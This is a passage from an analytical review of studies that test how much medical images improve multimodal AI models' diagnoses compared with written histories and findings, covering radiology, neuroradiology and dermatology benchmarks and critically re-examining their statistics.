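In *MEDSYN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the findings and removed the pictures instead. They collected 398 English cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case records and 54 Chinese ones. Each case has about eight images on average, which can include scans, microscope slides and laboratory tables. The model chooses between four diagnoses. On the English cases, the researchers gave nine models the history with the raw images, and then with the experts' written findings in place of the images. They also gave three small models the images without the history. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the nine models.

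| Model | History and images | Images without history | History and written findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 64.1 | not reported | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.5 | not reported | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 48.2 | not reported | 65.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision (7B) | 38.7 | 42.2 | 52.3 |
| Lingshu (7B) | 36.9 | 44.0 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 33.9 | 34.4 | 50.5 |

All the models did better when they were given an expert's written findings from the pictures. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model from late 2025, gained almost 15 points, so poor reading of medical images is not limited to GPT-4's generation. Some of that gain probably came from hints about the diagnosis in the findings, though. The findings summarize what specialists said in the case discussion, including any interpretation they offered, and a pathologist's interpretation of a slide can come close to naming the disease.

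With the raw images, o3 beat the large Qwen model by about 16 points, and it still led by almost 10 when both models got written findings instead. Differences in how well they read images therefore explain only part of the gap.

More surprisingly, the three small models did better without the history. Chen and colleagues think the models give too much weight to a history that fits many diseases and too little to images that could help distinguish those diseases. To test this, they replaced the history with random text of the same length. Accuracy again rose above the baseline, by 0.8 to 4.8 points, and in Lingshu relatively more attention went to the image tokens.

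By contrast, Wei and colleagues found that removing the record made their models worse. The answer options may explain much of the conflict. *MEDSYN* uses wrong options chosen to resemble the right one, such as a closely related type of tumour in the same organ. A history of weight loss and stomach pain can't distinguish two such tumours, but a slide might. *MedReaMM* gives no options, so the model must first work out which organ and what kind of disease to consider, and the history helps it do that.

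The evidence for over-reliance is also weak. The improvement was 28 cases out of 398 for Lingshu, 14 for HuatuoGPT-Vision and 2 for Qwen2.5-VL, and all three started fairly close to the chance level of 25%. The experiment doesn't show that o3 or GPT-5.2 would do better without the history. Because it had no arm with the history alone, its results also don't give an image gain for any model.

### Measuring how far a picture moves the answer

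Chen and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model gives a finding the same weight in a picture as in words. Their measure, Evidence Sensitivity, uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. They record these with all the evidence, remove one item, such as the CT scan, and record them again. The sensitivity is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If P is the set with the item and Q the set without it, and M is the average of the two, the distance is

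$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 if removing the item changes nothing and 1 if the two sets have no answers in common.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the woman with the red patch:

| Evidence | Lyme disease | Cellulitis | Ringworm |
|---|---|---|---|
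| History alone | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| History and photograph | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| History and written description | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the photograph, the averages in M are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The first sum in the formula is 0.188 and the second is 0.200, so the sensitivity is half their total, or 0.194. The same calculation for the written description gives 0.406. By this measure, the model is about twice as sensitive to the description as to the photograph.

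To summarise many cases, Chen and colleagues square the difference between the two sensitivities in each case, add up the squares, and divide by the sum of the squared sensitivities to text:

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\sum (S_\text{image} - S_\text{text})^2}{\sum S_\text{text}^2}$$

For the woman alone, this is (0.194 − 0.406)² / 0.406², or about 0.27. Perfect agreement would give 0. A model that never changed its probabilities in response to a picture would score 1, and the three small models averaged 0.98, 0.95 and 0.93. In some cases a picture changed their probabilities a lot and the written finding hardly changed them, which also raises the score, so the models weren't simply ignoring the pictures. But their responses to a picture and to the same finding in words were nearly unrelated. With microscope slides, the picture changed their probabilities less than the words did in over 70% of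 cases.

The measure doesn't show whether the model moved towards the right answer. If the first two rows of the table were reversed, so that the photograph took the model from 70% sure of Lyme disease to 60% sure of cellulitis, the sensitivity would still be 0.194. Chen and colleagues point out that the model with the lowest average error was also the most accurate, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. When they told the models to give priority to pathology images, the error for microscopy fell. The models also got 1, 3 and 6 more cases right out of 398, but gains that small could easily be luck.

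### How much doctors gain from the same pictures

If doctors also gained little from the pictures in these tests, we could learn little from a model's small gain about how well it reads images. In *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis*, Agbareia, Omar and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three primary care doctors 120 short cases, each with four possible answers. They chose 100 pictures from a public database and 20 from recent *New England Journal of Medicine* challenges, and wrote a history for each.

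They report that GPT-4o scored 70.8% from the text alone, Claude 59.5% and the doctors 39.5%. With the pictures, the reported scores are 84.5%, 67.3% and 78.8%, so the doctors appear to have gained 39 points and GPT-4o only 14. But the doctors' 78.8% can't be right. They scored 70.7% on the 100 database cases and 71.7% on the other 20, and no average of those two numbers is 78.8%. Weighting each group by its number of cases gives the following percentages:

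| | Text only | Text plus image | Image gain (points) | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 85.8 | 15.0 | 51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 20 |
| Three doctors | 41.4 | 70.9 | 29.5 | 50 |

The doctors still gained about twice as many points as GPT-4o, but they had about twice as many to gain, so both gained almost the same share of what they could. That weakens the researchers' conclusion that models benefit less from images than doctors do, at least for GPT-4o. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o interprets images as well as a doctor, because the cases it got wrong without the picture were different from the ones the doctors got wrong, and may have been harder or easier to diagnose from the picture.

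GPT-4o scored high without pictures partly because of how the cases were written. The writers started from a picture with a known diagnosis and used epidemiological guides to choose the symptoms. They avoided obvious clues, but a model that has learned which symptoms usually go with which disease can often guess the intended diagnosis.

Claude got 11 of the 20 journal cases right without the pictures and 7 with them, while everyone else did better with the pictures. Agbareia and colleagues report Claude's drop as highly significant, with p below 0.001, but a paired test on these 20 cases can't support that. Even if the pictures turned four right answers wrong and corrected none, p would be 0.125.

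They also asked the models to explain their answers in 40 of the cases. GPT-4o referred to the picture in 33 explanations, but receiving the picture changed its diagnosis in only 8 cases. In one of those 8, it switched from melanoma to seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, giving the lesion's "stuck-on" look as the reason. An explanation that mentions the picture is therefore poor evidence that the picture determined the diagnosis.

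On the English *MEDSYN* cases, which are harder, two senior physicians scored 72.1% with the raw images, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 64.6%. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than the physicians when it was given the experts' written findings, but the physicians had read the images themselves. Specialists' scores also varied widely. On 47 of the eye cases, with figures, three ophthalmologists scored 76.6%, 51.1% and 48.9%, and GPT-4 scored 40.4%.

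### How often the history is enough

Doctors were measuring how much the history contributes to diagnosis long before they had AI models to test. *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975) followed 80 new patients at a general medical clinic. The physicians wrote down a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history, and again after examining the patient. In 66 patients (82.5%), the first diagnosis matched the one on record two months later. The examination was useful in 7 of the others, and tests settled the diagnosis in the remaining 7.

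Later figures are mostly somewhat lower. Benseñor (2003), in *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?*, cites a study of 630 patients in which 56% of diagnoses came from the history, and an American study in which 76% did. In India, *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000) reports that the history led to the diagnosis in 77 of 98 patients (79%). Doctors often don't even need the full history. According to *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988), doctors in 119 primary care visits thought of the correct diagnosis from the patient's main complaint alone in 78% of cases. The examination and quick tests mostly helped them rule out alternatives.

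These numbers give a rough idea of how much pictures might improve diagnosis in an ordinary clinic. If the history is enough for 56% to 83% of patients, everything else together can add 17 to 44 percentage points. That includes blood tests and listening to the heart as well as pictures, so a gain of 5 or 10 points might be most of what any reader, human or machine, could get from the pictures.

The older studies probably overstate slightly how much the history contributes to diagnosis. Referral letters can mention physical signs, and at least two of the patients in the 1975 study came with heart murmurs that their own doctors had already heard. The clinic's physicians also supplied the final diagnosis, so an unnoticed mistake would count as a correct diagnosis from the history. Hampton and colleagues warn against applying their figures outside this kind of clinic, and a dermatologist or an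 emergency doctor would expect to learn much more from looking at the patient. Case reports also differ from these studies because journals tend to choose patients who were hard to diagnose.

Accuracy also doesn't measure everything an examination or a picture does for a doctor. In the 1975 study, the physical examination changed the diagnosis in only 6 patients, but it changed how confident the physicians were in 25 cases, raising their confidence in 19 and lowering it in 6. The diagnosis stayed the same in at least 19 of those 25 cases, so a score based on the named disease would have shown no benefit in them.

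## Radiology cases with the history, selected slices and whole scans

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices, often more than a hundred, and the disease may be visible on only a few of them. In journal quizzes and case reports, someone has already selected those slices. A model that receives the whole scan has to find the abnormal slices before it can interpret them. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models with selected slices and with whole scans on a collection of 720 cases called RadM-Bench.

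Half of the cases are English teaching cases from Eurorad, a public website of the European Society of Radiology. The other half are routine cases from the private archive of a Chinese hospital, with histories in Chinese. Ten models from 2024 and 2025 received the history alone, and then the history with key images, which are slices a radiologist picked because they show the disease. For the routine cases, the models also received the history with the whole scan as a video, in one version with every frame and in another with every fifth frame. A typical routine case had 2 key images and 163 frames.

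### From a ranked list to a score

Each model listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two radiologists, who didn't know which model had written which list, gave every diagnosis a quality mark S. A wrong diagnosis got 0, the right general disease got 1, the disease with either its location or its cause got 2, and the disease with both got 3. Each mark was then multiplied by a weight W for its place in the list, which was 1.0 for first place, 0.8 for second, and so on down to 0.2 for fifth. The score for the case is the best of the five products:

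$$\text{score} = \max_i (W_i \times S_i)$$

One of the hospital's patients had swelling of the small bowel caused by an inherited lack of a blood protein, the C1-esterase inhibitor. The full diagnosis is hereditary angioedema with small-bowel involvement due to C1-esterase-inhibitor deficiency. An invented list for this patient would score as follows:

| Place | Diagnosis | Quality | Weight | Product |
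|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crohn's disease | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Angioedema of the small bowel | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | Intestinal lymphoma | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | Hereditary angioedema of the small bowel due to C1-esterase-inhibitor deficiency | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | Poor blood supply to the bowel | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The case scores 1.6. The complete diagnosis in fourth place adds nothing, because the vaguer one in second place earned more.

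A mean on this scale is hard to translate into accuracy. A mean of 1.14 could come from a model that gave a perfect answer in 38% of cases and a useless one in the rest, or from a model that nearly always put the right general disease first but seldom gave a more specific answer. A picture can also raise the score just by showing where the disease is. A model that puts "angioedema" first from the history alone scores 1. With a scan of the abdomen, it might add "of the small bowel" and score 2, though it may need to do little more than recognise the body part.

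### Score points and percentages

Key images raised the mean score of each of the ten models, by between 19.8% and 139.2%. The largest percentage increase was o3's on the teaching cases, where its score rose from 0.48 to 1.14 on a 3-point scale. That gain of 0.66 points was 26% of the improvement possible. The 139.2% increase is so large mainly because o3 started so low. From a starting score of 1.5, the same gain would have been an increase of 44%.

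Percentages can also make unequal gains look the same. On the routine cases, key images raised the score of o3 by 34% and of InternVL3-8B, a small open model from the Shanghai AI Lab, by about 33%, but o3 gained 0.20 points and InternVL3-8B about 0.14.

Every mean stayed below 1.5, which Wu and colleagues describe as too low to act on in a clinic. But no radiologist took the test, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. Full marks can also require information that a scan can't show. For example, doctors confirm a lack of C1-esterase inhibitor with a blood test, so a radiologist who saw only the history and the scan might reasonably stop at "angioedema of the small bowel".

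For six of the larger models, the key images raised the score in 20% to 28% of routine cases, lowered it in 4% to 12%, and left it unchanged in most.

### How much the radiologist's search is worth

The table gives the mean scores of the four commercial models on the routine cases.

| Model | History | History and key images | History and every fifth frame | History and all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
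| o3 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

All eight models that could take every frame scored lower with the full set than with the key images, by 5.3% to 31.4%. These percentages understate the loss, because most of each score comes from the history. o3 dropped 9%, from 0.79 to 0.72, but the key images had added only 0.20 to its score, so it lost about a third of that gain. GPT-4o also lost about a third of its gain, and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost two fifths. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost all of its gain, doing no better with the whole scan than with no scan.

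These losses give a rough estimate of how much the radiologist's choice of slices helped. The radiologist knew the case and could choose the two slices that showed the disease best. To get o3's score of 0.79, a hospital would need someone to do the same for every new patient, and that person would already have done much of the diagnostic work.

The estimate could be too high, because the whole scans were compressed video and the key images were stills. Compression might blur a hairline fracture or a small bleed. Taking the key images from the same compressed video would have removed this difference. The estimate could also be too low, because the whole scans included some expert help too. A radiologist had chosen the contrast settings that best showed the disease in each scan, such as lung tissue settings for a lung problem, and those settings could help a model locate the disease.

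Wu and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't pick out the important slices from so many. The results support this, since six of the eight models did no better with all the frames than with every fifth one, and InternVL3-78B fell from 0.68 to 0.57. A more direct test would be to mix the key images with more and more normal slices, or to give the model the whole scan and tell it which frames matter.

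The averages also don't show how much scores changed on individual cases. GPT-4o averaged 0.69 both with every fifth frame and with all the frames. With every fifth frame, its score differed from its key-image score in 64 of the 360 cases. With all the frames, it differed in 239, of which 110 were better and 129 worse.

### Teaching cases and routine cases

The key images helped the commercial models much more on the teaching cases than on the routine ones. o3 gained 0.66 points on the teaching cases and 0.20 on the routine cases, without reaching the maximum score on either. From the history alone, it scored 0.48 on the teaching cases and 0.59 on the routine cases. The teaching cases evidently had less informative histories and more informative images for o3.

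One likely reason is that teaching cases had more pictures, typically six key images compared with two for routine cases. Their pictures also tend to be clearer, since their authors chose them to illustrate a disease. Rare diseases, which made up 46% of the teaching cases and 9% of the routine ones, don't explain the difference. Among common diseases alone, o3 gained 0.67 points on the teaching cases and 0.18 on the routine ones.

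The models may also have seen the teaching cases in training, because some have been online since 1999. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test for it. If o3 had memorized the cases, the pictures rather than the histories probably triggered recall, because its history-only score on these cases was low.

The open models, by contrast, did better on the routine cases. With key images, InternVL3-78B scored 0.48 on the teaching cases and 0.75 on the routine ones, so the routine cases weren't harder for every model. o3 scored more than twice as high as InternVL3-78B on the teaching cases but led by only 0.04 on the routine ones, which is well within the margin of error. A hospital that used the teaching cases to choose between the two models would have expected a far bigger difference than it would have found in its own patients.

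InternVL3-78B was developed in China and may be better at Chinese. The researchers checked whether the language held the other models back by translating the Chinese histories into English with another AI model and repeating the test. All ten models did worse, and o3's score fell from 0.59 to 0.40. The researchers conclude that Chinese was not a handicap, and suggest that the translation lost information. But if it lost enough information to cut o3's score by a third, it could also have hidden a benefit from reading English.

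*Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* also points to a gap between published cases and ordinary ones. It reports much lower accuracy on brain scans than earlier tests did, and attributes the difference partly to those tests' use of selected quiz cases from a journal.

### Cases with many selected images

*Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MedThinkVQA, a test that also draws its cases from Eurorad. It has 720 test cases, averaging eight images each, and the model chooses from five diagnoses. The gains are easier to interpret than RadM-Bench's because the score is plain accuracy. All figures are percentages, except the gain, which is in points.

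| Model | History only | History and all images | Image gain | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (low reasoning effort) | 36.5 | 52.9 | 16.4 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (thinking) | 38.8 | 50.6 | 11.8 | 19 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 24.0 | 40.7 | 16.7 | 22 |
| Lingshu-32B | 32.1 | 43.2 | 11.1 | 16 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.2 | 29.6 | 6.4 | 8 |

These gains apply to cases that the researchers selected to need pictures. They removed every case that four large text-only models all answered correctly, then repeated the step with four smaller models trained for the task. The two steps removed 1,254 cases. If GPT-5.2 had got all of those right both with and without the images, putting them back would cut its gain from 16 points to 6. After this filtering, GPT-5.2 still scored well above chance (20%) from the history alone.

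Accuracy on MedThinkVQA rose as the researchers revealed more of the images. GPT-5 scored 32.6% with no images, 43.2% with two fifths of them and 47.4% with four fifths. An expert had selected every image, and two clinicians who reviewed 778 of them judged that 88% supported the diagnosis. In RadM-Bench, by contrast, more frames often lowered the score. Most frames of a whole scan show normal tissue or repeat the previous frame. More images seem to help when most of them contain evidence, and to lower accuracy when the model has to find the evidence itself.

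The two clinicians, a radiologist and a surgeon, also diagnosed 96 of the cases and got 77.1% right. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 57.2% on the full set. Some of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the answer options. When a case had more wrong answers than they needed, they kept the ones o4-mini had picked. Other models will probably pick those answers more often than doctors will.

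Yao and colleagues also gave models an expert's written summary of the images. This nearly doubled GPT-5's accuracy on 200 cases, raising it by 42 points. When GPT-5 had to write its own description or summary first, its accuracy fell by 7 to 9.5 points. The researchers conclude that the models reason well enough once they have the findings in words, but have trouble reading the images and putting them together.

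But some of the 42 points came from leaked diagnoses. In one example, the answer is situs inversus totalis, a mirror-image arrangement of the internal organs, and the expert wrote in the summary that the X-ray suggested it. In another, the answer is a tear where the kidney meets the ureter, and the summary describes a breach there. A model could answer both correctly by matching the summary to the options. The drop when GPT-5 used its own descriptions is better evidence that it reads images poorly, because nobody had leaked the diagnosis into those descriptions.

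The cases are public, so contamination is a concern here too. The researchers checked for it by comparing the wording of each model's answer with the wording of the question, and found little overlap. But a model that had memorized only the diagnosis would pass this check.

### What GPT-4V got from brain scans

Earlier tests of GPT-4V, now of historical interest, found an even bigger difference between diagnosing from images and diagnosing from written descriptions. *Impact of Multimodal Prompt Elements on Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4(V)* (Schramm, Preis and colleagues, 2024) used 30 difficult brain MRI cases. For each case, two trainee neuroradiologists picked up to four slices and wrote a description of the findings. GPT-4V answered three times for every combination of inputs, and an answer counted as correct if its first three diagnoses included the right disease.

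| Input | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Slices | 4.4 |
| Slices with arrows marking the findings | 2.2 |
| Slices and history | 21.1 |
| Description | 56.7 |
| Slices and description | 60.0 |
| History and description | 61.1 |
| Slices with arrows, history and description | 67.8 |

The final version in the journal *Radiology* reports 69% for the full set of inputs, according to *Optimising Multimodal Prompts for GPT-4V in Brain MRI Diagnosis*.

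GPT-4V almost never named the disease, even when an expert had found the right slices and arrows pointed to the abnormality. In the researchers' regression, the description multiplied the odds of a correct answer for a given case by about 83, the history by about 3.3 and the slices by about 2.1.

GPT-4V never received the history alone, so these results don't show how much the images add to it. In the closest comparison, adding slices with arrows to the history and description raised the score by 6.7 points. That is 6 more correct answers out of 90, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. The trainees also knew the diagnosis when they wrote the descriptions, though they avoided terms specific to it.

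Suh, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy and Diagnostic Reasoning of Multimodal Large Language Models*, examined more closely what GPT-4V could identify in images. They made 401 quiz cases from a radiology journal and marked the model's explanations as well as its diagnoses. It identified the type of scan for 97.4% of the images and the body part for 92.2%. But it located the disease correctly in only 35.2% of cases and described the findings fully correctly in 30.4%.

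GPT-4V's first three diagnoses included the right one in 198 cases, but it located the disease and described it at least partly correctly in only 123. In at least 75 cases, it listed the right diagnosis without doing both. It may have detected more in the images than it described, but it probably got many of those diagnoses from the history. The five models in the study correctly diagnosed 36% to 61% of the cases with a history, but only 2% to 25% of those without one. The two groups contained different cases, so the history may not explain the whole difference. The two radiologists correctly diagnosed 80.3% and 68.3% of all the cases.

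In *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions*, Sussan, Brawley and colleagues (2026) report a much better result for GPT-4V, which chose the right answer from four options in 22 of 29 cases (76%). They always gave the model the text with the images, so the score could have come largely from the text and the options. They also asked the model how much it had relied on the images, and its answers averaged 66%. The average was higher for the 7 wrong answers than for the right ones, which Sussan and colleagues see as a possible sign of error. A simpler explanation is that some histories contained little useful information, which would make those cases harder and also raise the model's reported reliance on the images.

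They also summarise earlier radiology tests, whose results seem to conflict:

- Huppertz and colleagues, in *Revolution or risk?*, found that GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 8.3% with images alone to 29.1% with context. This is a gain from adding text.
- Albaqshi and colleagues tested six models on 56 neuroradiology cases. Accuracy was 21.5% to 63.1% with images alone and 62.5% to 76.8% with text as well, which is again a gain from text.
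- Hayden and colleagues, in *Performance of GPT-4 with Vision on Text- and Image-based ACR Diagnostic Radiology*, found that GPT-4V got 81.5% of text-only exam questions right and 47.8% of those with images. These were different questions, and those with images may have been harder.
- Busch, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Text and Image Analysis*, found that GPT-4V beat text-only GPT-4 on 207 cases with 1,312 images. Both the input and the model changed.

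By contrast, text-only GPT-4 beat GPT-4V on general case reports in the similar comparison by Hirosawa and colleagues. Pictures may matter more in radiology cases, or the change of model may explain the difference.

### How well the newest models see

Newer models are much better at some visual tasks. Callaghan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning*, asked models whether two scans of the same brain were correctly lined up. One was an MRI scan, which shows anatomy, and the other a PET scan, which shows where a radioactive tracer has collected. They took 52 correctly aligned pairs and made a shifted or rotated copy of each, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

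With the MRI scan laid half-transparent over the PET scan, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) got 67.3% right and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) got 87.5%. When also given one aligned and one misaligned example, GPT-5.2 got 88.5% and GPT-6 Astra got 97.1%.

A harder version showed only the outlines of brain structures from the MRI scan, drawn over the PET scan. Without examples, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored exactly 50%. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 74% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 75%. GPT-6 Astra raised no false alarms but missed about half of the misaligned pairs and reliably caught only the large errors.

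These results are a reason to expect the newest models to read key images better than the models in RadM-Bench did. GPT-5.2, the latest OpenAI model that Yao and colleagues ran both with and without the images, was well behind GPT-6 Astra at judging alignment without examples. It is uncertain how much of that improvement would carry over to diagnosis, because judging alignment takes little medical knowledge and no search. Callaghan and colleagues always showed the central slice from each of three directions, and shifting or rotating a scan affects nearly every slice. A small bleed, by contrast, might appear on only 2 frames out of 163.

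## Skin disease from photographs and from descriptions

A model rarely has to search a skin photograph for the disease as it would a whole scan, because the diseased skin usually fills the frame. That skin is also a dermatologist's main evidence, so if pictures improve diagnosis anywhere, they should do so here. But doctors also have unusually exact terms for describing skin, and a few of them can convey everything a doctor would have seen in the photograph.

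Suppose a 61-year-old woman has a bump on her nose. A model could receive her case in three versions:

| Version | What the model receives | Likely first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| History without description | A bump on the nose for a year, painless and slowly growing | A harmless mole |
| History with description | The same history and the words "pearly papule with telangiectasia" | Basal cell carcinoma |
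| History with photograph | The same history and a close-up of her nose | Basal cell carcinoma, if the model picks up the shine and the blood vessels |

A pearly papule (a small raised bump) with telangiectasia (fine, visible blood vessels) is the textbook appearance of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Adding the photograph can correct a wrong diagnosis made from the history alone, but it can at best confirm one made from the history and this description.

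Such descriptions can be very short. In *The Role of AI-Generated Clinical Image Descriptions in Enhancing Teledermatology Diagnosis*, two senior dermatologists worked from written descriptions of patients' photographs. Descriptions by other dermatologists averaged 8 words, and ChatGPT-4's averaged 74. At least one of the two readers had a matching diagnosis among their first three in 85.3% of cases with the short descriptions and 82.5% with the long ones. Counting a case as a success if either reader was right inflates both figures, but the dermatologists' short descriptions worked about as well as ChatGPT-4's long ones.

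### Experiments with a text-only arm

Very few researchers have tested one model on skin cases with the history alone, the photograph alone and both. *Evaluating the Diagnostic and Treatment Capabilities of GPT-4 Vision in Dermatology* (Pillai, Parappally-Joseph and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with a September 2023 version of GPT-4V, using six photographs and one written scenario for each of nine common conditions. GPT-4V named the right condition for 54% of the photographs alone and for 8 of the 9 scenarios alone (89%). When it received each scenario with a matching photograph, it again got 8 of 9.

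These results show almost nothing about what a photograph adds. The text-only scenarios described visual signs as well as the history, and GPT-4V got only one of them wrong, so the photographs could correct only one answer. That case was squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, which GPT-4V recognised in only one of six photographs. Pillai and colleagues also paired the failed scenario with a photograph of this cancer that GPT-4V had diagnosed correctly from the image alone, and the answer was still wrong. In two other cases, GPT-4V misread the photograph alone but answered correctly when it also had the scenario. The text seems to have determined the answer each time, though three cases are very few.

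They also report that the photographs significantly improved the treatment advice, from 3.93 to 4.07 out of 5 (p below 0.01). That can't be right if the two raters gave whole-number marks. They give a Wilcoxon test statistic of 0 for the nine pairs, which means the advice scored higher with the photograph in every pair. The average would then have risen by at least half a point.

A much larger paired test exists for the mouth, where doctors also diagnose largely by looking. Hassanein, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-based diagnostic gain of ChatGPT-5 and gemini 2.5 pro*, collected 200 patients with biopsy-confirmed lesions. They gave both models a written case, then the same case with photographs and any X-rays. By their main analysis, the images raised ChatGPT-5's top-1 accuracy from 45% to 62%, closing 31% of the headroom, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62% to 64%. (Their abstract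 gives ChatGPT-5's gain as 19 points, but their results by type of lesion add up to 17.)

ChatGPT-5's accuracy rose 17 points when photographs were added to written cases that already described each lesion's site, size and appearance. Gemini got 62% right from the text alone, a score ChatGPT-5 reached only with the photographs. The photographs may therefore have made up for ChatGPT-5's weaker use of the text more than they added information missing from it. ChatGPT-5 could also switch automatically between a faster model and a slower reasoning model, and adding photographs may have affected which one answered.

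Gemini's overall gain from the images was small, but its results changed more for some types of lesion. With the images, it got 10 more of the 70 reactive lesions (growths and sores caused by irritation, for example) right and 4 fewer of the 68 inflammatory or infectious ones. Two specialists, who always had both the text and the images, scored 81%, so the cases contained enough information for both models to do better.

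### What the patient's story adds to a photograph

Most recent skin studies start with the photograph and add text, so they measure how much the text helps. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used consultations for hospital patients at Yale, in which doctors send a dermatologist photographs with a short request. Some requests suggest a diagnosis, so the researchers separated these from the rest. They counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the model's first three.

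OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 23% from the photographs alone in both groups. Adding the request raised this to 32% when it suggested no diagnosis and 47% when it did. LLaVA-Med, the small model that answered Yes to every question about chest X-rays, rose from 4% to 37% when the request suggested a diagnosis. Since it got so little from the photographs, it was probably repeating the referring doctor's idea. A text-only arm would have shown how much of the 37% depended on the photographs.

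Adding text also made some correct answers wrong. When the request contained no suggestion, GPT-4.1 gained about 16 correct answers per 100 cases and lost about 8. SkinGPT-4, a dermatology model, lost 84% of its correct photograph-only answers, but it had only about 19 of them. Jiang and colleagues describe the 84% as a share of all cases, though their own figures imply that the share of cases harmed was much smaller.

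Results are less consistent for photographs taken by the public. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) tested three inexpensive models on 78 cases from SCIN, a collection of photographs that members of the public submitted of their own skin. They tested the models with the photographs, and again with the patient's age, sex, skin type, symptoms, their duration and the part of the body affected. Because there were no biopsies, they checked whether a model's first diagnosis matched one listed by either of two dermatologists. A third dermatologist matched one of those diagnoses 58.1% of the time.

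The table compares the arms of these experiments. All figures are percentages. Scoring differs between rows, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Model and cases | Text only | Images only | Text plus images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, nine conditions (Pillai and colleagues) | 89 | 54 | 89 |
| ChatGPT-5, mouth lesions (Hassanein and colleagues) | 45 | not tested | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mouth lesions | 62 | not tested | 64 |
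| GPT-4.1, hospital, no diagnosis suggested (Jiang and colleagues) | not tested | 23.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1, hospital, diagnosis suggested | not tested | 23.1 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SCIN (Dolphin and Knowles) | not tested | 55.1 | 50.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SCIN | not tested | 43.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SCIN | not tested | 34.2 | 39.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash did worse with the patient's information, but its 4.5-point drop amounts to three or four of the 78 cases. Claude's gain may partly be due to wording. When it had only the photographs, about a tenth of its diagnoses used names too specific to match any of the dataset's 370 categories, and those counted as wrong.

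Google also used SCIN photographs to test AMIE, its system for diagnostic conversations. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025), patient actors consulted both AMIE and primary care doctors by text chat, where they could upload skin photographs, heart tracings and medical documents. AMIE did better than the doctors on most measures, including diagnostic accuracy. But the actors could send the images in every consultation, so the comparison with doctors doesn't show how much the images improved diagnosis. The scenarios would also exaggerate any improvement, because specialists deliberately wrote them so that neither the history nor the image was enough on its own, and chose photographs that dermatologists found ambiguous. The histories were written to fit the pictures and may differ from what the real patients would have said.

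Skin classifiers trained for one task are an older kind of AI and have been tested more fully. Early systems used only the picture. One from 2017 was trained on about 130,000 images and matched dermatologists at telling certain cancers from harmless growths. *JI-ADF* (2026) is a later classifier that combines an ordinary photograph, a dermoscopic image (taken through a lighted magnifier held to the skin) and data about the patient. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.796 from the patient data alone, 0.799 from the photograph alone and 0.807 from the dermoscopic image alone. It scored 0.834 with the patient data and the photograph, and 0.866 with all three.

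Patient data alone did surprisingly well, almost matching either image. When the classifier already had both images, adding patient data no longer raised this score, but it did raise the share of diseased cases caught from 46% to 54%. *Skin Lesion Phenotyping via Nested Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2025) separated facts about the lesion from facts about the patient and found that adding either kind to the image generally helped. The separation is useful because facts about the lesion may already be visible in the photograph.

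### The image encoder against the full model

In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, the 10-point average gap between MedGemma and its encoder, MedSigLIP, varied between sets of photographs. The researchers gave the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma the photographs and a list of diseases, but no patient history. The last column of the table shows its accuracy when they asked it to describe the lesion before choosing a disease. All scores are percentages.

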